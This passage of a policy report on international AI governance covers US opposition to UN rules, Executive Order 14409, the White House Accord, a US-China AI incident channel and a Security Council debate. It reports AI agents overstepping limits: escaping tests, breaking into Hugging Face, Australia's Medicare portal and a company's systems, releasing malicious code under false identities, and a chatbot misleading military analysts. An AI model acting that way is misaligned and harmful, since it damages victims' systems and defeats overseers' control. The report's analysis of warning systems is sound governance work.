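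A better reply is that Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" covers international rules that would burden companies very differently. Requiring a licence before training a model might delay every new model. A duty to report an escaped agent within a few days would require almost nothing of a company until an agent escaped.

Trump also repeated his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), and said they came from "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) quotes the comparison at length. Even if some people exaggerated the dangers of climate change, that would not show whether developers can control their agents. OpenAI had by then admitted that its agents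 broke into Hugging Face.

Trump still called AI "amazing, but we have to be careful", as Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, and said that American law enforcement would rein in the industry if necessary. The threat of prosecution may make companies more careful, but prosecutors usually act after a crime and have no general duty to warn a foreign government that an American company's agent is inside that government's computers.

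### Sovereignty

American officials want national governments to make decisions about AI because voters can remove a national government but not the staff of an international agency. They also present American technology as a way for other countries to gain more control of their own affairs. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) contrasts global governance with the pursuit of "real AI sovereignty", which countries would build with American help.

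Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, answered the first part of this argument in September 2025. He said in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* that the UN's new AI bodies "are not top-down power grabs" and that regulation stays with sovereign states. He was right about the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can bind anyone. But some governments want more. The Finnish-Norwegian institution would set standards, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called in September for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Kratsios's worry about where dialogue might lead is therefore reasonable, though it is a poor reason to avoid talking.

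The argument also applies to countries that American AI affects. Australia had no say over the OpenAI agent that entered its Medicare portal in June, and learned of the intrusion twelve weeks later. A government that cares about sovereignty has good reason to want prompt notice of such an intrusion, and giving it would not transfer authority over American companies to Australia or the UN.

Buying American technology can create a different dependence, because the US government may restrict the supply. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, writing with Tanner and colleagues, argued in July 2026 that the administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had damaged its own hopes of exporting American AI. A country that runs its public services on an American model might also hesitate to complain about that model's safety, just as users of Chinese models might.

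### Distrust of the United Nations

In his September speech, Trump said the UN must stop imposing the agenda of "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected". His complaint was about the UN as a whole, but it helps explain why his administration would not want the UN to handle AI. The administration has also withdrawn from the World Health Organization (WHO).

Some reasons for caution are more specific. WHO was slow to declare emergencies over Ebola and COVID-19. The UN's Scientific Panel has not fully explained how it protects itself from outside influence. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so WAICO's members could together have far more influence there than the United States, whose companies a rule would mainly affect. Any American government would also hesitate to send the results of dangerous-capability tests to an office that employs citizens of rival states.

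In practice, Washington uses the UN when it finds it useful. Esther Brimmer, a former American diplomat, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026) that the administration had just paid $725 million in overdue regular dues and that Trump thanked the Security Council for a resolution on Iran. He did not threaten to leave the UN. Brimmer thinks he sees peace and security as its main purpose and would prefer that it had no other. That view might allow a role for the Security Council in an AI emergency, since the United States has a veto there.

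Distrust of the UN is also not a reason to reject cooperation elsewhere. The evaluation network has no UN officials, and the United States already belongs to it through CAISI.

### The race with China

Trump told the UN that "whoever wins super intelligence wins," using his new name for AI, and said that the United States was far ahead of China, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. The United States leads in computing power, with about 75% of the total in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with about 15% for China, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN Scientific Panel's July report.

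The administration's strongest argument is that if the United States and China both signed a limit on AI development and only one obeyed it, the violator would gain an advantage that might be hard to reverse. The United States faces the greater risk because journalists, courts and whistleblowers would be more likely to expose an American violation than a Chinese one. It therefore has reason to demand reliable verification before it accepts a limit.

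The argument is much weaker against a warning system, because telling another government that an agent has attacked its network reveals little about how to build a better model. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that AI beyond human control is a danger "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Being first would not protect the United States from a failure of its own models, and the country with the most capable models may well be the first to have a serious failure. If the United States' lead is as large as Trump says, it can also spend a few more weeks on testing without losing that lead.

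### Exports and Pax Silica

The administration's main offer to other countries is access to American AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote exports of "full-stack" packages, which include chips, data centers, models and the software that runs on those models. Kratsios presented the policy to Asian and Pacific ministers the next month in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025). A White House adviser also spoke about adoption and economic growth at the UN's Global Dialogue a year later.

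Pax Silica is the coalition behind this policy. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths, the metals that many electronic parts require. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. All four also backed the Finnish-Norwegian call three months later, counting the European Commission's signature as the EU's. They evidently saw no contradiction between joining an American supply chain and asking for control of frontier models.

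The same summit produced the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. Tanner and colleagues describe it as an agreement on a pro-growth approach to AI. It is about as large as WAICO and, like WAICO, concentrates on spreading AI.

Pax Silica's first practical project is a platform that records where goods come from and who is handling them, so that trusted shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals can pass through customs faster. A pilot will begin in Panama's ports. The State Department expects to fund three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. These records might one day also help governments see where large numbers of AI chips are going, but they would not show what a trained model can do.

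### The offer on biological weapons

Trump has made one proposal to use AI for international safety. In *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (Trump, 2025), he said his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that all countries could trust, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive role.

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and of its own biological defense programs.

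An AI system could avoid some of these problems by working from outside. It might compare a country's official declarations with scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and flag inconsistencies for people to investigate. But equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and illegal programs are rare, so most alerts would concern innocent laboratories. Other governments would also ask who had trained the system and whether it examined American laboratories as closely as Russian or Chinese ones.

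It is unclear what became of the offer. Trump gave no design or timetable in the speech, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times did not list biological weapons among the main topics of his address a year later. The proposal still deserves attention from governments that want American cooperation, because Trump was willing to support an international check, with a role for the UN, when it served an existing treaty and the United States would build the technology.

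### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe two parts that matter for early warning:

- Officials decide through a classified process which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to such a model before releasing it.
- The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, which helps companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and patch weaknesses in software. Participation is voluntary.

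The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval. It does not directly mention testing, and the only purpose it gives for the 30 days is to identify covered models. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead, while CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is only consulted. CAISI has separate agreements with five developers to evaluate their models before release, and in August it was unclear whether this work would be connected to the new access.

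Even if officials use the 30 days for thorough testing, they will see a model late. Suppose a company finishes training in January, uses the model internally and releases it in July. The government might first see it in June, after five months in which thieves could have stolen the weights or an agent could have escaped. Because the 30 days are counted back from release, they don't cover a model that the company never plans to release, such as the research prototype in the Hugging Face breach.

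The clearinghouse could do more for other countries, because people everywhere use the same software. When an American company patches a flaw, customers in Kenya or Finland can install the patch too. But attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and they can attack anyone who has not yet installed it, as happened with WannaCry. Foreign governments would therefore benefit most if the clearinghouse warned them before an urgent patch came out, so that hospitals and power companies had staff ready to install it.

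### The White House Accord

On 29 September, a week after his UN speech, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" here means all AI. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

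The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord includes Google and Meta, which did not join the Paris Call. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but is not one of the six companies in the accord. The accord also sets dates, which the Paris signatories did not do. It is odd that a president who calls safety warnings a hoax obtained these promises, but they fit his administration's view that Washington, not an international body, should deal with American companies.

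The auditors might notice the kind of mistake OpenAI made in June, when employees let a test continue after an alarm, if they can read test logs and question staff. They probably won't if they only review written policies. Each company hires its own auditor, so auditors may fear losing the client if they are too strict. Financial auditors have the same incentive to be lenient, but they also face regulators and lawsuits. If the companies and officials keep to the timetable, the auditors will start work up to a month before they have minimum standards to apply.

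Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The government could use federal contracts to put pressure on it, but so far Trump has used that power for a different purpose. On 5 June he signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

### What other countries could learn through Washington

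Together, these measures could give the US government better information about frontier models than any international body has. Other governments would benefit only if the US shared it.

| Measure | What Washington may learn | What other countries may receive |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with five developers | How models perform in tests before release | Methods and findings that CAISI chooses to share |
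| Access under Executive Order 14409 | What a covered model can do, up to 30 days before release | Whatever officials decide to pass on |
| Treasury clearinghouse | Software flaws and progress in fixing them | Patches, once companies publish them |
| White House Accord | Whether companies have safety teams, auditors and minimum controls | Better-run companies, and any audit findings that become public |

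Better safety inside American companies would help everyone, even if the US government shared nothing with other countries. If an auditor persuades OpenAI to watch its tests more closely, fewer AI agents will reach foreign computers. For a country such as Australia, preventing intrusions this way may be worth more than a system that warns of them.

But some incidents will still happen, and the American measures do little to ensure that the affected country is told. The Australian intrusion took place sixteen days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Neither of the order's two main parts would have required OpenAI to tell American officials that a research agent had entered a foreign website, or required those officials to notify Australia. The accord sets deadlines for the companies' internal arrangements but none for notifying another government.

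The encryption warning spread more widely, but only Britain is known to have received it from Washington in confidence. Close intelligence partners can probably expect similar confidential warnings in future. Kenya belongs to the evaluation network and Germany to Pax Silica, but neither membership entitles a country to such a warning.

Washington may also have reasons to withhold information from other governments. The NSA protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so a weakness that an AI model finds can be useful to it until someone fixes it. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the software flaws it knows about or keep them for intelligence work. American agencies make that decision, so even a friendly government could not be sure that it had been told everything.

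The White House could ask the six companies to report any intrusion by their agents into a foreign system within a day or two, and could promise to tell the affected government at once. This modest change would fit the administration's own position, since it could be made through bilateral agreements, with no UN body and no limit on what companies may build. Helberg has already said that coordination on some threats is worthwhile, and the United States could propose the change when it hosts the G20 in Miami this month or the G7 in 2027.

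## The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States rejects global rules for AI, but in September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, it and China announced a narrow deal to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. A working channel would link the two governments best placed to find out whose agent caused an incident. As of mid-November, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

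### What the two governments agreed

The deal grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met for eight hours in New York on 20 September, according to a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two sides had agreed on a hotline or "incident line", Phoenix Television reported. Sing Tao Daily listed runaway agents among the main risks the line would cover.

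The White House announced the result on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own statement the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
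| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in dates is minor, although a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text. The difference in names could cause more trouble. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept "AI" in its statement. Outside the Trump administration, superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability, so a Chinese duty officer who received notice of an "SI incident" might mistake a minor escape from a test for something much worse. The two governments could prevent this by agreeing that both terms cover the same systems.

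They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

It is unclear which incidents belong in the military channel and which in the AI channel. According to a CNN report of 18 September, retold in Huxiu's commentary, a chatbot used by American special operations analysts wrongly concluded in the spring that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off when a senior analyst rejected the finding and the military called off its plan to board the ship. The Pentagon declined to comment. The commentary notes that the New York talks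 began two days after CNN's story, but neither government has linked the two. With an incident channel, Washington could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but only if someone had doubted the chatbot in time.

### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say when the channel would start or how it would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

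Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," Trump told NBC afterwards, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On 20 November he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint guardrails, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported.

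Bessent described a more specific agreement that day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version might forbid the defensive guns on some warships that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, but the second would not.

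Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting contains neither the guardrails nor the military rule. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. They also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI. Xi may well have accepted what Trump and Bessent described, since it resembles his own public position. But until China confirms it, other governments should treat it as only the American account of the conversation.

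It is also unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have been the only exchange. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentioned a separate session on AI. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin on 24 November, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

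### Earlier talks

The Biden administration held its only formal round of talks with China on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not schedule a second round.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement is narrower than the guardrails of 2026 but firmer, because both governments put it in their readouts. It is still only political, and neither side can check whether the other complies. It also does not stop either side from using AI to analyze the warnings a leader would base that decision on. That matters because AI can mislead people even when they are in charge. In the cargo ship case, people were in charge throughout, and a chatbot still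 nearly misled them into boarding the ship.

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety. He thought the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). This is a fragile basis for a crisis channel, because both countries would need the channel even more if China caught up.

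### How crisis channels work

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's main messages took nearly twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which began working on 30 August. It was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone of popular belief. Each side wrote in its own language. Writing gave translators time to work accurately and leaders time to think, and it left both sides with a record. Operators sent test messages every hour.

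The Washington-Moscow hotline was first put to serious use in the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. They could not confirm the pilots' intentions from the message, but Soviet forces could watch where the aircraft went.

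A 1971 agreement added rules on when to send a message. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained incident involving a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon that could create a risk of nuclear war. Because this included unexplained incidents, they had to send a message even if no one yet knew the cause.

The nuclear risk reduction centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, handle more routine messages. Duty officers work around the clock and exchange standard notifications, such as notices of missile launches. This gives the staff on both sides constant practice, so an urgent message arrives through a system they already know.

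In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use these centers for serious cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration used them in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The warning arrived, but Russia did not admit responsibility, which shows that a reliable crisis channel does not guarantee an honest answer.

### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defense ministries since 2008. The main problem has been getting an answer:

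- **April 2001:** An American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls for hours.
- **August 2022:** China cancelled several military dialogues after the speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan.
- **February 2023:** China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

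Kurt Campbell, then the top White House official for Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. The two countries restored most of their military contacts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

Analysts usually give two explanations. The first is that Chinese officials cannot easily speak for their government until the leadership has decided its position, which may take many hours in a crisis. The second is that Beijing has suspected that safety channels make American forces more willing to operate close to China. The second is less relevant to AI, because a warning about an escaped agent gives neither side a military advantage near the other's coast. The first applies fully, and agents can do a lot of damage while officials wait for instructions.

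Trade disputes could also interrupt the channel. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) warned that the new limits and an unfinished tariff deal would test the improvement in relations. If the officials who negotiate tariffs also run the incident channel, a breakdown in trade talks could close it. The two governments should assign the channel to people whose work would continue during a trade dispute.

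### What an AI channel would need

| Requirement | Precedent | Version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Named offices | The nuclear risk reduction centers | One office in each country that can reach both national leaders and AI companies |
| Round-the-clock staff | Hourly tests of the 1963 link | Duty officers who can acknowledge a message without asking for permission |
| Agreed triggers | The 1971 duty to report unexplained nuclear incidents | Agents inside the other country's systems, stolen weights, or a loss of control that could spread |
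| Message format | Standard notifications between the centers | What happened, when, which systems, what is still unknown, and the time of the next update |
| Supporting evidence | Aircraft movements that Soviet forces could observe in 1967 | Technical details that the recipient can check on its own networks |

The United States could probably name an office more easily than China. Bessent leads the American side, and his department already runs the clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. According to Huxiu's commentary, China had not yet made clear who would be responsible for the hotline.

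The triggers will be harder to agree on. The commentary describes a dispute over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and reports that China does not want one side to set the threshold alone. The two governments could avoid much of this dispute by listing observable events as triggers, as the 1971 agreement partly did. Officials can confirm that an AI agent has entered a foreign network much faster than they can agree on how serious the intrusion is.

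Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with links to China's state broadcaster, got a similar agenda from people close to the talks. Its *What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss* (2026) lists a shared definition of major risk, which incidents to report, the deadline for reporting them and what information to share. It also calls for consequences if a government fails to report. That would go beyond the nuclear and health conventions, which have no such penalties, and the United States is unlikely to accept it.

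A sender can support its message without handing over a model or a full set of records. It can first share the network addresses, times and file names connected with the attack, which the recipient can look for in its own systems. If one of the sender's laboratories controls the agents, the sender can announce the minute at which the laboratory will shut them down, so that the recipient can see whether the attack stops.

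If logs are too sensitive to share immediately, the sender can transmit a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file is altered. If the laboratory hashes each part of its logs separately, it can later reveal one part and keep the rest secret. The recipient can then check that nobody altered that part after the first message. But a hash cannot show that the logs were complete or accurate to begin with.

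### Accident or attack?

Suppose that one Saturday night AI agents working from rented servers in a third country break into an electricity company in Ohio and a port operator in Ningbo. American officials suspect China because the agents run on a modified Chinese open-weight model, while Chinese officials suspect the United States because the hacking tools resemble those an American laboratory uses in its tests. A laboratory in either country may have lost control of its agents, criminals may have built them, or a government may have ordered the attack and accepted some damage at home to hide its role.

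Each government would first have to question its own companies, which might know no more than OpenAI did in the first week after the Hugging Face breach. A government may therefore honestly answer "We do not know yet" for days, but a government that had carried out an attack would give the same answer.

A prompt and detailed message can still change the other side's judgment. Suppose officials in Washington think there is a 30% chance that the Chinese government ordered the attack. They estimate that Beijing would quickly send useful technical details in 60% of cases if it was innocent, but in only 15% if it was guilty, because the details could expose it. They can update the odds as follows:

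- Beijing sends the details: *(0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.15 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 0.11*, or about a 10% chance of an attack
- Beijing stays silent: *(0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.85 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 0.91*, or about a 48% chance

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why routine use matters. If Beijing almost never answered, whether innocent or guilty, Washington would learn nothing from its silence and the estimate would stay at 30%. Silence from an office that normally replies within an hour would be alarming. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore call for "a habit of talking" between the two capitals in *Before the first AI crisis*. But a guilty government could learn to send convincing messages, so details the recipient can check should count for much more than assurances.

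In the first hour, both offices should report the intrusions without blaming anyone, exchange the addresses of the servers and ask the third country to preserve the evidence. If a laboratory then recognizes its own agents, it can shut them down at an announced time. If the attacks continue after that, someone else is probably running copies, and both governments need to help potential victims defend themselves. In either case, leaders would have a reason to wait before retaliating. The channel would be much less useful if the attack were deliberate, although a direct warning might still discourage the attacker from continuing.

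### What the channel can do without a treaty

The 1963 memorandum took effect the day negotiators signed it, without a US Senate vote. The United States and China could start an AI channel just as quickly. They could exchange contacts, test the line every day and agree on a one-page form before negotiating a full list of triggers. They could also warn each other about dangerous flaws in widely used models and coordinate the release of fixes.

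The channel would not give either government a right to inspect the other's laboratories, and only domestic law could make companies report to their own governments. Abiri points out that incident reporting helps only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

Other countries would not automatically receive information about incidents. The Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta noted that American models had attacked systems in Mexico as well as in the United States, and that their developers had been slow to find out. Under the September deal, the United States might tell China about such an attack without telling Mexico. The two countries might prefer to settle an embarrassing incident between themselves.

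On 28 September, a reporter asked whether the US-China dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied with China's usual position that the UN is the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Since no UN body handles AI alerts, the two governments could promise to send any country whose systems are affected the same notice they send each other, using the UN's directory of cybersecurity contacts where possible. They would lose little secrecy, since each would already have given the information to its main rival.

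## The Security Council debate and the demands of developing countries

On 23 September 2026, two days before the White House announced its incident channel with China, the UN Security Council met to discuss the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI. The Council can give orders to every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can block them. No developing country has a permanent seat, unless China is counted as one. In other meetings that year, many developing countries asked mainly for computing power, skills and open models so that they could use AI.

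### Why France brought AI to the Council

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea chaired a three-hour debate on 24 September 2025, whose transcript is in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a research center at New York University.

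France called the meeting while it held the Council's presidency, which rotates monthly. It argued that AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise in cyber, biology and chemistry, meaning knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. A model that helps more people attack a power grid or make a pathogen could threaten international peace, which the Council is responsible for maintaining.

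Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the session, gave a second reason in an October article, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to secure their models better, but serious accidents happened that summer. Besides the Hugging Face breach, he cited versions of Anthropic's Claude that entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments had heard about every incident.

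His examples are weak evidence of a threat to peace, because no state attacked another and the damage was limited. But the Council has acted on dangers that did not involve an attack. In September 2014, it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, after the virus had killed more than 2,000 people.

### What the four speakers proposed

The Council heard from Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. Most of the proposals below come from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio's call for licences comes from Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

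| Speaker | Sharing information | Standards, limits and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism | Licences for frontier AI; international agreements that promote AI which is safe by design |
| Altman | Fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents; secure channels for sharing new threats | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks |
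| Amodei | Notification of incidents significant to global security | Narrow agreements that every country can support; ways to evaluate models and verify promises; common tests for misuse and loss of control |
| Delangue | Mandatory sharing of the full record of an agent's actions | Stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosure |

All four wanted better incident reporting. Bengio's common definition of an incident would have to come first, since governments cannot classify incidents consistently without it.

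Altman wanted the secure channels to include critical infrastructure operators and technical experts as well as governments. This would help because power companies, for example, often have to install fixes themselves.

Delangue favored much more openness. An agent's trace is the step-by-step record of what it did. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face's timeline of the July breach contains about 17,600 actions over five days. Other companies could use such a record to recognize a similar attack, but it may also contain working attack methods and stolen passwords. A developer could give the full trace to victims and national response teams immediately, and publish an edited version after they have fixed the flaws.

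Amodei's example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States should find this easy to accept, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means. For the same reason, a ban would change little unless it also required governments to check whether models could help develop them. An agreement on loss of control would be harder to reach because there is no existing ban to build on.

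Bengio also challenged the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, adding that the companies could choose to slow down. His criticism applied to Altman and Amodei, who were asking governments for safeguards while their companies kept building more capable models. Altman said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe, but he did not say who would judge that evidence.

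British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said governments could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*). The United States opposed new global governance structures, and China called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, wanted each state to decide on its own controls and said any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. A strictly intergovernmental dialogue would exclude the companies that hold most of the evidence.

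### What the Council could order, and the veto

The Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures such as sanctions, and all UN members must comply.

In 2004 the Council used these powers to make general rules. Resolution 1540 requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. No AI treaty contains a duty to warn other countries, but the Council could create one in a single vote. A resolution similar to 1540 could require every state to make AI developers report escaped agents and stolen model weights, and to warn any country at risk.

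Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and Russia have both objected to international control in principle, and either could veto the resolution. The United States could vote even though the resolution would place new duties on American companies, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from some votes on peaceful settlement, not from votes under Chapter VII.

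The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) concludes that even a dedicated committee or agenda item on AI would need a consensus among the permanent members that does not exist. It also finds that members have done little to work out when AI would meet the test in Article 39. The founders designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors, but finding out who is running an AI agent, or whether anyone is, may take weeks.

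The veto can delay action even when everyone agrees that a danger is real. In March 2020, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a worldwide ceasefire during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Council took more than three months to support him, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization. Non-binding statements can also be hard to agree on, because all fifteen members must accept the text. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that talks before a September 2026 statement on terrorism were tense, partly because of disagreement over language on new technology.

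The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting. Any UN member can alert the Council to a situation that might endanger peace, so a country could raise an intrusion by a foreign company's AI agent. The Center on International Cooperation recommends regular briefings on AI and better use of the Council's existing expert groups. Security Council Report (2026), an independent organization that follows the Council's work, proposes a working group of governments and outside experts to share information. It also calls for ways to raise serious cyber incidents when formal discussion is difficult.

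Such meetings would be too slow for an urgent warning, but they could give fifteen governments the same account of an incident and put public pressure on a state that had kept quiet.

### What other countries asked for

The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. The speakers wanted different things. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (China Daily, 2026) reports that Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused a handful of technology companies of running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He called for regulation of big technology companies and AI. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung was more concerned that AI would deepen inequality. He promised a global AI hub that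 would bring together international organizations, development banks, industry and universities.

The consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, had revealed a similar difference. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most others put safety first. Respondents had to choose between priorities, so the ranking does not show that governments thought safety unimportant. It also combines rich and poor governments. But most governments have no frontier developer to supervise, and many lack the computers and engineers they would need to use AI well.

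According to the Scientific Panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for everyone else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states. Users elsewhere can rent American or Chinese machines, but the owners of those machines or their governments can cut off access. The Panel found that the AI divide also depends on who can influence how companies develop the technology.

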